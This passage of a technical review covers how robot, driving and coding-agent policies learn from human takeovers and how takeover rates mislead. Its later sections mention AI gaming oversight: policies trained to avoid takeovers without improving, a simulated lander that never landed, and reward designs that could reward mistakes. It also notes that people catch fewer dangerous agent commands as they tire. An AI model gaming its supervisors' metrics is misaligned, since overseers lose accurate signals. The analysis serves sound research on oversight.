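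With the program as supervisor and 10,000 steps of training, the full method succeeded 81 percent of the time. It succeeded 42 percent of the time without the preferences, and 4 percent without direct copying of the corrections. A version that copied the supervisor's action in the predicted states, instead of just preferring it to the policy's, succeeded 36 percent of the time. In those states, the earlier correction was apparently better than the policy's action but still not the right one.

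All these experiments took place in simulation. Real traffic is harder to predict, though a simple physics model that treated every other vehicle as stationary still gave 78 percent.

### Learning from rejected plans

To reduce needless recovery motions, Jiang and colleagues used a headset that shows the operator the gripper's planned path, drawn in the workspace. The operator can take over before the robot follows it. The policy plans 30 actions at a time, or 1.5 seconds of movement, and makes a new plan every 10 actions.

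During a takeover, the policy keeps planning from wherever the operator has moved the arm, but the robot doesn't carry out the plans. Jiang and colleagues' method, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), counts a plan as rejected if the operator keeps control. It treats the plan on display when the operator lets go as accepted and leaves it out of the rejected examples. Each rejected plan, A⁻, forms a pair with the 30 actions the robot actually carried out from the same position, A⁺. Training then minimizes

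−mean[ln σ(β(ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)))]

plus the usual loss for copying the original demonstrations. Here ℓ is the loss for imitating a sequence of actions, which is low when the policy would readily produce that sequence.

If a two-second takeover starts just as the policy makes a plan, the policy makes four plans at half-second intervals. The operator accepts the last one, which leaves three pairs. In the third pair, the last 10 of the 30 preferred actions are the policy's own because they come after the operator has let go.

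PHIL doesn't need to assume that a correction stays right in later states, because the operator's actions and the plan start from the same real position. It assumes that an operator who keeps control is rejecting the plan, but one who is halfway through placing a lid may simply want to finish. PHIL also uses only plans made while the operator is in control, so it usually leaves out the plan that provoked the takeover, which would be the best evidence of what the operator feared.

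Averaged over four real tasks and several amounts of demonstration data, PHIL succeeded 70.3 percent of the time and HG-DAgger 44.0 percent. But only PHIL's corrections came from operators who had the preview. A smaller comparison separated the effect of the learning method from that of the preview. The table shows success rates averaged over the four tasks, with 25 attempts at each. Every policy learned from five episodes with corrections. In the mixture, two of the five were collected with the preview and three without it.

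| Training method | Without preview (%) | With preview (%) | Mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 37 | 40 | 52 |
| PHIL | 31 | 54 | 12 |

The preferences helped only when all the corrections came from operators with the preview. When some came from operators without it, PHIL did worse than the original policy, which averaged 16 percent. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. HG-DAgger nearly matched PHIL's best result by copying the mixed corrections, so a team that can't ensure early takeovers would do better to copy the corrections than to learn preferences from them.

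### Choosing the moment

Taking over earlier is not always better, as the drawer experiment in *TimelyDAgger* showed. TimelyDAgger therefore adjusts the robot's threshold for requesting help by looking at what the expert does first:

- If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and the threshold falls.
- If there is no such reversal and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the request came too early, and the threshold rises.
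- Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

An engineer could use the same signs to sort human takeovers. If the person reverses what the AI just did, that suggests something had already gone wrong. If they do what the policy would have done, that suggests the policy would have coped. If they do something different without reversing anything, they may have correctly predicted a mistake or misread what the AI was about to do.

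In one block-stacking task, 88 percent of the expert's actions under TimelyDAgger covered the part of the task that the policy needed to learn, and the retrained policy succeeded 81 percent of the time. When the expert took over only after a failure, those figures were 24 and 29 percent. The comparison doesn't show that TimelyDAgger chooses better moments than people do, because the rule of waiting for a failure stood in for human supervisors, and the expert was also a program.

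In *PIVOT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that a teacher can step in too early. The teacher is a language model, not a person, and it helps a smaller model, the student, learn logic puzzles the student almost never solves alone. The student starts a solution, the teacher continues it for up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the student finishes it. Training rewards correct answers and teaches the student to match the teacher's predictions in the part the teacher wrote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the student later works alone.

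| Student's tokens before the teacher steps in | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 14.8 | 0.6 |
| 512 | 50.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,024 | 49.9 | 17.9 | 3.8 |
| 2,048 | 51.6 | 12.5 | 3.3 |

A short attempt by the student before the teacher took over helped in all three games. To test whether this was only because the later parts of a solution are more useful to learn from, Yang and colleagues had the teacher write the opening as well. Performance on Minesweeper fell substantially, so the student seems to have learned more when the teacher built on the student's own work.

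In one Survo puzzle, for example, the student set up the problem, and the teacher then filled all ten missing cells in the student's notation. The student finished the answer in all four attempts. When the teacher went first, it introduced new notation and filled only two cells before handing over. The student then failed all four times, although the teacher could finish from the same point. When the teacher waited for 2,048 tokens, the student solved the remaining cells but reached the length limit before giving an answer, so waiting hurt performance partly because of that limit.

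The PIVOT teacher steps in at a fixed point whether or not the student has made a mistake, so the timing of its takeovers doesn't show which part of the student's work was wrong. PIVOT's results are relevant to when help teaches the most.

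## Sharing out success and failure when control changed hands

Whether an episode succeeds or fails is also evidence about the policy. Suppose the policy resumes driving at step 95 and the car reaches its destination at step 199. The policy drove 180 of the 200 steps, but the car might never have arrived if the person hadn't driven the other 20.

### Crediting every step

One simple rule credits each step with the discounted reward that followed it. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the mistake at step 60 gets γ¹³⁹, or 0.247, slightly more than the γ¹⁴⁰, or 0.245, given to the sensible action at step 59, only because the mistake came later.

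The same rule also goes wrong after a failure, when it penalizes the person's correction more than the mistake that made it necessary. If the car leaves the road at step 150, for a reward of −1, the mistake gets −0.40 and the last step of the correction gets −0.57.

More data would not necessarily help. Suppose the policy alone would arrive 20 percent of the time after the mistake, but a person always takes over and succeeds. Suppose a good action at step 60 leads to arrival 95 percent of the time, because the policy occasionally fails later when nobody is watching. The log then shows a higher arrival rate after the mistake (100 percent) than after the good action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALOE* that values fitted to such a log describe a mixture of old policies and human operators, which nobody could use as the car's driver.

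### Outcomes only for the last stretch

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* proposes HABC, which uses the record of who was in control to decide which steps an outcome applies to. If nobody took over, the outcome applies to the whole episode. Otherwise, it applies only to the steps the policy took after it last regained control, which are steps 95 to 199 in the example. No outcome applies to the human's correction, but the policy copies it, and a successful correction also shows how quickly the task can progress.

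The method therefore gives no credit or blame to the mistake at step 60 or to the 60 sound steps before it. This avoids rewarding the mistake but loses some good examples.

HABC learns two things from the outcomes. Viability, p, is the probability that the policy will succeed from the current state, and the method estimates it from both successes and failures. Efficiency, V_e, is minus the number of steps left until success, and the method estimates it from successful driving by either the policy or the person. Each action then has two advantages:

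- A_v is the change in the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), from one state to the next.
- A_e = −1 + V_e(s′) − V_e(s), which is zero if the action brings success exactly one step closer.

The weight for copying an action from a successful stretch is

g = 1 + tanh((1 − p)·A_v + p·A_e)

Suppose the car wastes a step, so that A_e is −1, and its chance of success does not change. The weight falls to 0.28 if that chance is 0.9, but only to 0.90 if it is 0.1. Wasted time therefore lowers the weight most when success is nearly certain. When the car is in trouble, the weight depends mainly on whether an action improves its chances. Failed stretches help train the viability estimate, but the policy does not copy them.

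The tests used a two-armed robot and three tasks with soft objects: putting a marker in a pencil pouch and zipping it, standing up a paper bag and putting a bottle in it, and filling a drawstring bag with snacks. Training began with 200 demonstrations per task, and each later round added 100 runs by the policy. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 trials.

| Training | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
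|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36 | 44 | 12 |
| HABC, first phase | 60 | 78 | 22 |
| HABC, best checkpoint after further rounds | 92 | 88 | 38 |

In the first phase, HABC did better than every competing method given the same amount of online training. The last row is less comparable because it reflects more data and choosing the best checkpoint. In the later rounds, HABC also used g to weight the corrections.

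None of the published comparisons changed only the rule for assigning outcomes. The closest competing method applied outcomes across handovers, but it also used a single value function and discarded every action below a cutoff. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the whole method than for this rule.

The way the researchers collected data also gave the rule few stretches in which the policy resumed driving after a correction. In about half of the failing runs, an operator took over and completed the task, so the policy never resumed control and the episode supplied no outcome. This could make the viability estimate too optimistic. If the policy succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and operators rescue 30 of the 60 failures, only 40 successes and 30 failures remain, and the policy appears to succeed 57 percent of the time instead of 40.

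### A position the person chose

If the policy resumes driving, it starts wherever the person left the car. A careful driver steers past the van, straightens up and hands back control on an open road. The policy may then reach the destination without having done anything difficult.

This does not make the viability estimate wrong, because viability is the chance of success from a particular state, and the policy did succeed from that one. But that success doesn't show whether the policy could have reached the state by itself. The labeled data can end up with many examples of easy driving after handbacks and hardly any successes on the approach to the van. Runs without a takeover can supply those successes if the policy sometimes gets through the hard part alone. At the start of the snack-bag task, it did so in only about one run in eight.

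A poor handback causes the opposite problem. If the person returns control while the car is pointing at the curb and the car then hits it, HABC gives everything the policy does after the handback a weight of zero, even if the policy braked as well as anyone could.

### Keeping the earlier stretch in the calculation

Other methods assign an outcome to the driving before the takeover too, but try to stop the person's skill from inflating it. In Yang and colleagues' method, ALOE, the policy's stretch ends in failure when a person has to step in. The learned values also come from the target

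r + γ·E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from the current policy

At step 74, the next state is the one in which the person took over. A method that used the recorded next action would use the value of the person's steering. ALOE instead uses the value of the action the policy would take there, so a rescue raises the estimated value of the mistake only if the policy could perform the rescue itself.

ALOE succeeded at folding laundry 58.7 percent of the time. The success rate was 50.3 percent for a version whose value function left out the robot's actions, and 45.0 percent for one that also fitted values to recorded outcomes. This order is consistent with the argument, but each figure has an uncertainty of about six percentage points.

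Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, keep the credit for success and subtract a penalty from part of it. Their method, PACT, works in three steps:

1. A model trained on demonstrations estimates from camera images how far the task has progressed. If the estimate falls before a takeover, PACT treats the steps from the start of the fall as suspect, up to the point where progress recovers or the person steps in.
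2. At the takeover, PACT compares the learned values of the person's action and the policy's. If the policy's action has the higher value, the learner must be overrating it, and the gap sets the size of the penalty.
3. PACT subtracts the penalty from the value targets of the suspect steps, with the most weight on the latest ones.

Suppose the suspect stretch is steps 60 to 74 and the gap is 0.3. If the weight grows at a moderate rate, step 74 loses 0.30 and step 60 loses 0.11. Liu and colleagues chose this pattern because the evidence against early actions is weaker. In the running example, however, the pattern puts the smallest penalty on the only real mistake.

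On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for HIL-SERL, a method that learns from corrections without adjusting credit around them. People controlled the arm for 32.3 percent of steps with PACT, down from 47.1 percent with HIL-SERL. PACT also trains the policy directly toward the person's action and away from its own, so the change in credit may not explain the whole gain.

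Part of the correction may also deserve no credit. *ROVE* (2026) describes operators who use motion capture to control a humanoid robot with their own bodies. After taking over, even skilled operators hesitate or pull back the robot's hand while they adapt to its pose. The method therefore places its penalty for failure at the end of this adaptation rather than at the takeover. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, and the penalty is 500. If the operator of the car took until step 80 to adapt, the total reward would be −638 from step 60 but −118 from step 81.

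Steps 0 to 59 would carry the penalty as well. But the method fits its values with a loss that gives more weight to the better outcomes from similar states, so clean drives through the same stretch of road can offset the penalty. Over three rounds of training, the humanoid's success rate rose from 45.0 to 80.0 percent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent at putting bread in a toaster. When trained to copy the corrections with HG-DAgger, the robot often hesitated and did worse at both tasks than when trained on demonstrations alone.

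The table shows what each method would assign in the successful episode. It includes Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their pilot study.

| Method | Policy before takeover (0–74) | Correction (75–94) | Policy after handback (95–199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit every step | Success | Success | Success |
| HABC | No outcome | No outcome, but the policy copies it | Success |
| ALOE | Failure | Success | Success |
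| PACT | Success, less a penalty where progress fell | Success | Success |
| ROVE | Failure | Failure until the operator adapts, then success | Success |
| Q-OIL | Task reward | Task reward plus a bonus | Task reward |

The last column is partly hypothetical, since operators using ALOE and ROVE also finish the task once they have taken over.

### Q-OIL: a bonus for following the person

Q-OIL's two value functions, or critics, keep its bonus b for each step of human control from flowing back to the mistake that provoked the takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues train them toward these targets:

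- Task critic: r + γ·E[Q_TD(s′, a′)]
- Optimistic critic: r + b·ν + γ·E[Q_TD(s′, a′)]

Here ν is 1 if the person is in control and 0 otherwise, and a′ comes from the current policy. Because both targets use Q_TD for the next state, the optimistic critic can add at most one bonus to an action, however long the correction lasts.

Suppose a clean drive would have arrived 20 steps sooner, at step 179, and the policy has learned to repeat the rest of the recorded episode, including the correction. With b = 0.1, the values at step 60 are:

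| Learner | Good action | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One critic with the bonus | 0.30 | 1.81 |
| Two critics | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The policy would learn to make the mistake with one critic, but using two prevents this and still gives it an incentive to copy the person if it gets into trouble. At step 75, the person's action has an optimistic value of 0.39, compared with 0.29 for an equally good action that nobody demonstrated.

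The policy maximizes the optimistic critic's value, with a little weight on copying the corrections directly. As people take over less, bonuses become rarer in the data, and Teegavarapu and colleagues expect their influence to disappear. It does on average, but an action that only the person has taken in a given state keeps its full bonus there, and loses it only as the policy tries that action unaided.

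In simulation, where the progress-based supervisor decided when to take over, Q-OIL learned faster and reached higher success rates than the competing methods on three tasks. It also outperformed them when four people supervised two of those tasks. One person then supervised a real robot arm that put a pen in a bowl, unbuttoned a shirt and inserted a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30 percent less human effort.

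The clearest test of the bonus used a two-armed robot with a pretrained policy. The competing method combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections, which is what Q-OIL does when b = 0.

| Task and measure | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a backpack's side pocket, success | 0% | 50% |
| Same task, training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube, success | 30% | 70% |
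| Same task, training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods learned the first part of each task, such as picking up the bottle, but they differed in how well they learned the harder second part. Each coffee figure comes from only ten trials. Each bottle figure comes from 30, so luck during testing is unlikely to explain the difference there, but a single training run per method could still have gone unusually well or badly.

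### What the log has to keep

These methods depend on records that many logs lack. HABC requires a record of who was in control at each step, and a misplaced boundary would give its viability estimate false labels. One label for a whole block of time is too coarse. HABC counts a 50-step window as a correction if a person controlled at least 10 of the steps, so without a flag on each step, up to 40 of the policy's steps could be attributed to the person.

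PACT needs both the policy's and the person's preferred actions at the takeover. An engineer can reconstruct the policy's action later by running the policy on the saved observations, but only if the log identifies which version was in control. ROVE needs the time at which the operator had adapted, which no control switch records.

When a controller smooths or blends commands, the executed action can differ from the one the policy proposed. Learning the effects of actions requires the executed action, while judging the policy requires the proposed one.

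In their survey, Gao and colleagues add the purpose of the correction to this list. Pulling a robot's hand away from a hazard protects the robot but does not show how to finish the task. They also recommend recording an episode as assisted even if the policy completes the last part alone. Otherwise, the statistics would count the successful drive to step 199 as a success for the policy and omit the 20 steps that may have made it possible.

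### New errors and inherited ones

Language models that work through software tools raise the same question, even when no person ever takes over. Suppose a shopping agent must buy item A with a gift card. It selects item B by mistake, checks B's stock, continues with B after a tool's reply reveals the mismatch, switches to A, and finally pays by credit card. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, developed a training method called ECHO that labels such steps by what the agent could have known at the time:

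- A new error breaks a requirement when the information in view should have prevented it. Selecting B and paying by credit card are both new errors.
- An inherited consequence carries forward an earlier error that the agent cannot yet see, as when it checks B's stock.
- A missed correction leaves an error in place although the agent can see it and could fix it. Continuing with B after the mismatch appears is one.

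A fourth label marks a successful correction, such as the switch to A.

Another language model does the labeling. It first reads the whole record to find candidate errors and trace their effects. Then it judges up to eight actions separately, seeing only what the agent saw before each one, so that hindsight doesn't make a reasonable action look careless.

The penalty for a consequence is split equally between new errors and missed corrections, and inherited consequences carry no separate penalty. Repairing one's own error earns a reward of at most half the penalty for making it. Without this limit, an agent could gain reward by creating errors and then fixing them, much as a single critic with a bonus can make a driving mistake look beneficial.

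Diao and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks. The competing agents also differed in ways unrelated to credit assignment, so comparisons between versions of ECHO are more informative. On a customer-service benchmark, the larger model scored 9.51 points higher than a version that learned only from the final outcome, and 2.77 points higher than one that penalized only the first error. Finding the first error accounted for most of the gain. Among ECHO's components, judging actions without hindsight mattered most.

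In the driving example, step 60 is a new error if the camera showed the lane clearly. If the camera first shows the car drifting at step 66, steps 61 to 65 are inherited consequences. Steps 66 to 74 are missed corrections if the policy held the wheel straight although it had room to steer back. If it was already steering back as well as possible, those steps are not missed corrections, and ECHO would not penalize them. The takeover at step 75 does not show which label fits, because the person may have noticed the drift earlier or later than the camera showed it.

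Splitting a penalty equally works better for a handful of tool calls than for ten steering commands a second. If each of steps 66 to 74 counted as a separate missed correction, the mistake at step 60 would receive only a tenth of the shared penalty.

Diao and colleagues use equal shares because you can't tell from a single record how much each error mattered. Suppose the policy steers wrongly at step 60 and fails to steer back at step 70. Either error alone might have been enough to cause the takeover, or it might have taken both. The record would look the same in both cases, but correcting step 60 would prevent the takeover only in the second.

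## What the number of takeovers shows

A count of takeovers over many drives can sometimes show whether the error at step 60 or the one at step 70 caused a takeover, which a single record can't show. Engineers also count takeovers to judge whether a policy is improving, but this is harder because the supervisor may change along with the policy.

### Comparing an action with its alternative

Suppose the car reaches the same situation at step 60 in twenty drives. It steers wrongly in ten of them, and the person later takes over in eight of those. It steers well in the other ten, and the person takes over in one. If the steering made no difference and the nine takeovers fell at random among the twenty drives, eight or more would happen in the drives with wrong steering only about once in 365 tries.

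This comparison doesn't require guessing the takeover delay, because it counts any takeover later in the drive. Like RLIF's value estimates, it distinguishes a bad action from a good action in a bad state. If rewards weren't discounted and each drive ended at the first takeover, RLIF's Q would be −0.8 for the wrong steering and −0.1 for the good steering.

The number of drives needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. With five drives of each kind, and takeovers in four and one, luck alone would produce a split that large about one time in ten. If the wrong action raises the chance of a takeover from 10 percent to only 20, a standard formula for the number of drives of each kind gives

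n ≈ 7.85·[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

or about 200. Here p and q are the two chances, and the factor 7.85 allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. An engineer who tested all 75 steps before the takeover this way could expect nearly four false alarms even if none of the steps mattered, and would need fresh drives to check the suspects.

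The number of takeovers can also resolve the case of the two errors, as long as each error sometimes occurs without the other. The table shows takeovers per ten drives under two explanations.

| Step 60 | Step 70 | If either error is enough | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

The explanations differ only in the middle rows. If a policy always makes both errors or neither, it never produces those rows, so even a million drives would not show which explanation is right. To find out, the engineer has to change one action while holding the other fixed, which is easiest in simulation.

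If the policy steers wrongly mainly in the rain, and people take over more readily in the rain, the weather could account for the whole difference in takeovers. Comparing rainy drives only with other rainy drives removes this problem but leaves fewer drives to count. No two situations are exactly alike, so someone also has to decide which ones to pool. That decision is difficult when drivers override a speed controller in one curve and accept it in a similar one.

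Coding agents, which write and run code for a user, leave enough records for this kind of counting. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, with 2 million agent actions. The action that ends an agent's planning stage makes up 0.1 percent of all actions but 14.7 percent of the last actions before a user interrupts. File commands, such as listing or deleting files, make up a similar share of the last actions, but that is close to their 12.3 percent share of all actions.

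These figures also suggest roughly one interruption for every two finished plans. Users of Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, interrupt 4.5 percent of turns. If that rate holds for all 229,000 turns, about 1,500 interruptions followed about 3,000 finished plans. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, gives a comparable figure in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026): users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action.

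When the agent ends the planning stage, the user can judge the whole plan before the agent changes any code, so a takeover at that point doesn't mean that ending the stage was a mistake. Any fault lies somewhere in the plan, and finding it would require comparing different plans for the same request.

### Three numbers in one rate

A takeover rate combines the policy's behavior with the supervisor's:

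R = b·d + (1 − b)·u

Here b is the share of behavior that is bad, d is the chance that the supervisor detects bad behavior and takes over, and u is the chance of an unneeded takeover when the behavior is good.

Suppose 10 percent of behavior is bad, and people take over needlessly from 2 percent of the good behavior. If they catch 90 percent of the bad behavior, the rate is 0.09 + 0.018, or 10.8 percent. If they start to catch only 50 percent, it drops to 6.8 percent, although the policy is the same. Meanwhile, bad behavior that nobody catches rises from 1 percent of all behavior to 5 percent. An engineer who assumed that people still caught 90 percent would calculate

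b = (R − u) / (d − u) = (0.068 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 0.055

and conclude that the policy had nearly halved its errors.

Changes in supervision can also hide progress. In the shape-placing study by Wang and colleagues, the incompetent robot was going to fail in 75 percent of trials, and its supervisors' error rates imply that they corrected it in 67 percent. The competent robot was going to fail in 25 percent, and the error rates imply corrections in 32 percent. That 32 percent would have been 24 percent if people had held the competent robot to the same standard as the incompetent one. Nearly a quarter of the corrections to the competent robot were unnecessary, compared with less than 1 percent of those to the incompetent robot.

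### Trust, fatigue and effort

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that drivers may take over test cars less often as they come to trust them, even if the cars have not changed. But in Wang and colleagues' study, when the robot moved directly or made its destination clear, people corrected a competent robot sooner than an incompetent one. The competent robot had about 14 to 16 percent of its path left when people corrected it, and the incompetent robot had 4 to 5 percent.

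Both claims may be right. The participants had at most about an hour with the robot and believed that their pay depended on its success, so they had good reason to keep watching. A safety driver who has supervised the same car for months may expect more of it but look at the road less. Higher expectations would raise the takeover rate and less attention would lower it, so correcting a rate for "trust" requires knowing which effect is stronger.

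An Anthropic experiment gives more direct evidence that people catch less as a session goes on. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before acting, and one request partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If an agent proposed dangerous commands at a constant rate, that change alone would cut rejections of them by about 70 percent.

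Fatigue is only one possible explanation. Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50. The testers also knew the project wasn't their own. Answering a request is different from watching an agent and deciding when to step in, so the percentages may not apply to human-gated takeovers.

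Planting known mistakes is still useful because it directly measures d, the share of mistakes that people catch. Suppose the takeover rate has fallen to 6.8 percent, and people catch 50 of 100 mistakes the engineer plants. With u still at 2 percent, the formula gives b = 10 percent, so the policy has not improved. Sampling error in d alone leaves a range of roughly 8 to 13 percent for b. The planted mistakes also have to be about as noticeable as the real ones.

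When taking over requires more effort, both d and u fall. In MILE's model, with a value gap of 2 for bad actions and 0 for good ones, raising the effort required from 1 to 3 lowers d from 84 to 16 percent and u from 16 to 0.1 percent. If 10 percent of actions are bad, the takeover rate drops from 23 percent to less than 2 percent, so making the control less convenient could look like a large improvement in the policy.

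The supervisor's threshold for taking over also affects how quickly the policy learns. Spencer and colleagues trained their simulated car with supervisors ranging from very strict to very lax, and compared the results after 200 steps of driving. Both extremes slowed learning. The strictest supervisor took over so readily that the car visited a narrow range of states and needed more expert actions. An even stricter supervisor would eventually do all the driving, as in behavioral cloning. The most lax supervisor gave too few corrections for the car to learn from.

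These simulated supervisors never varied their thresholds, so the best setting would not carry over to people. The measure of error also put the lax supervisor at a disadvantage, because it compared each action with the expert's best one and could penalize a car for driving that its own supervisor tolerated. Still, a low takeover count early in training can mean that the policy is getting too little help.

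### Asking the drivers

One way to interpret a falling takeover rate is to compare it with a measure that doesn't depend on takeovers. Schwager and colleagues did this with the speed controller that learned from drivers' overrides. After each drive, the controller moved its stored speeds only about halfway toward those the driver had chosen with the pedals, because drivers tend to react late and too strongly.

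Time under override fell by more than half, while average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Satisfaction with the speeds themselves rose from 3.06 to 4.14, and 40 of the 43 drivers rated them higher. If drivers had intervened less only because they were tired of it, they probably would not have liked the controller more. But practice could have affected both the ratings and the overrides.

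Part of the fall also came from the way the researchers counted overrides. Drivers could override the controller with a pedal or by changing its set speed. The adaptive version remembered earlier set-speed changes, and only new ones counted as overrides. A driver who always wanted to go 5 km/h faster had to raise the set speed on every drive with the original version but only once with the adaptive one. This is convenient for the driver, but the lower count exaggerates how much the controller's other choices had improved. The share of time under pedal override, which didn't have this problem, fell from 22 to 12 percent.

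Six drivers were less satisfied overall with the adaptive version. Several drivers preferred its speeds but rated the original higher overall, mainly because the adaptive version didn't explain why it departed from the displayed speed. They couldn't express that complaint with a pedal.

### How often people interrupt coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupt Claude Code in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupt it in about 9 percent. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a request and stopping. The agent presumably doesn't get worse as its users gain experience. Over the same range, the share of sessions in which people let the agent act without approving each step rises from about 20 to over 40 percent.

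Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving actions one by one to watching and stepping in. New users can reject a bad action when the agent asks permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Longer turns could also raise the rate per turn, since they offer more opportunities to interrupt. If turns became twice as long and the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, the rate would rise from 5 percent to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

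A takeover rate depends on whether it counts takeovers or the steps the person controls. In the running example, if the drive lasts 200 steps and the person takes over once, for 20 steps, the takeover frequency is 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent. The ratio of the person's steps to the policy's is 20 to 180, or 11 percent. Guo and colleagues calculate both figures for their web-agent users, since a person who takes over once and finishes the task differs from one who repeatedly trades control with the agent.

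In Baumann and colleagues' data, the interruption rate stayed roughly stable over eight months, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent. Interruptions also capture only a small part of users' dissatisfaction. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7 percent of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake and step in. Both counts miss some failures, because a session may leave no record if the user abandons everything the agent produced.

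Some interruptions don't involve a fault. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But 7 percent came from users who had already received enough help, another 7 percent from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, and 5 percent from users who had changed their requirements.

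Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that the agent had improved and that people hadn't merely stopped checking. However, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, which makes this evidence weaker.

### Disengagements of self-driving cars

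Under rules dating from 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on California's roads reported each year how far the cars had driven and how often the automation had "disengaged", a count of takeovers that the state made public. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the reports to question the safety of a planned robotaxi. Its developer, Nuro, had recorded 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so the rate had tripled from 0.49 to 1.55 per thousand miles.

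That increase is too large to be luck, but it could have several causes. The cars may have driven worse or driven on harder roads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the disengagement rate reflects test conditions as well as the system's behavior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that testing a new component is likely to produce a different rate from testing a finished car. Nuro's safety drivers may also have become more cautious, which would raise the rate and possibly make the tests safer.

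Comparing companies is even harder. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports are not meant for that purpose. They leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under a commercial deployment permit, so a company that does its hardest testing elsewhere can report a lower rate in California.

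*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the stronger objection that treating the count as a safety score gives companies a reason to improve the count instead of the car. The quickest way would be to tell safety drivers to wait longer before they take over. This would lower both d and u without changing b, and make testing more dangerous. A company could also train its cars to avoid takeovers without driving any better, much as the simulated lander avoided them by never landing.

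It was unclear which takeovers counted. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as involving either a failure of the technology or a situation in which safety required the driver to take control. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies with identical cars and drivers could have reported very different numbers if they followed different readings.

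California dropped the reports on April 28, 2026. Companies now report cars stuck in traffic lanes, miles driven, crashes and, during testing, hard braking. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second, at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The hard-braking count doesn't depend on how long a supervisor waits before taking over, but it can't detect a car that should have braked and didn't.

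A test driver's takeover still counts if it follows a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that keeps the automation from driving reliably. If the driver takes over because a normally working system has chosen a bad path, the new reports will probably not include the event unless it ends in a crash.
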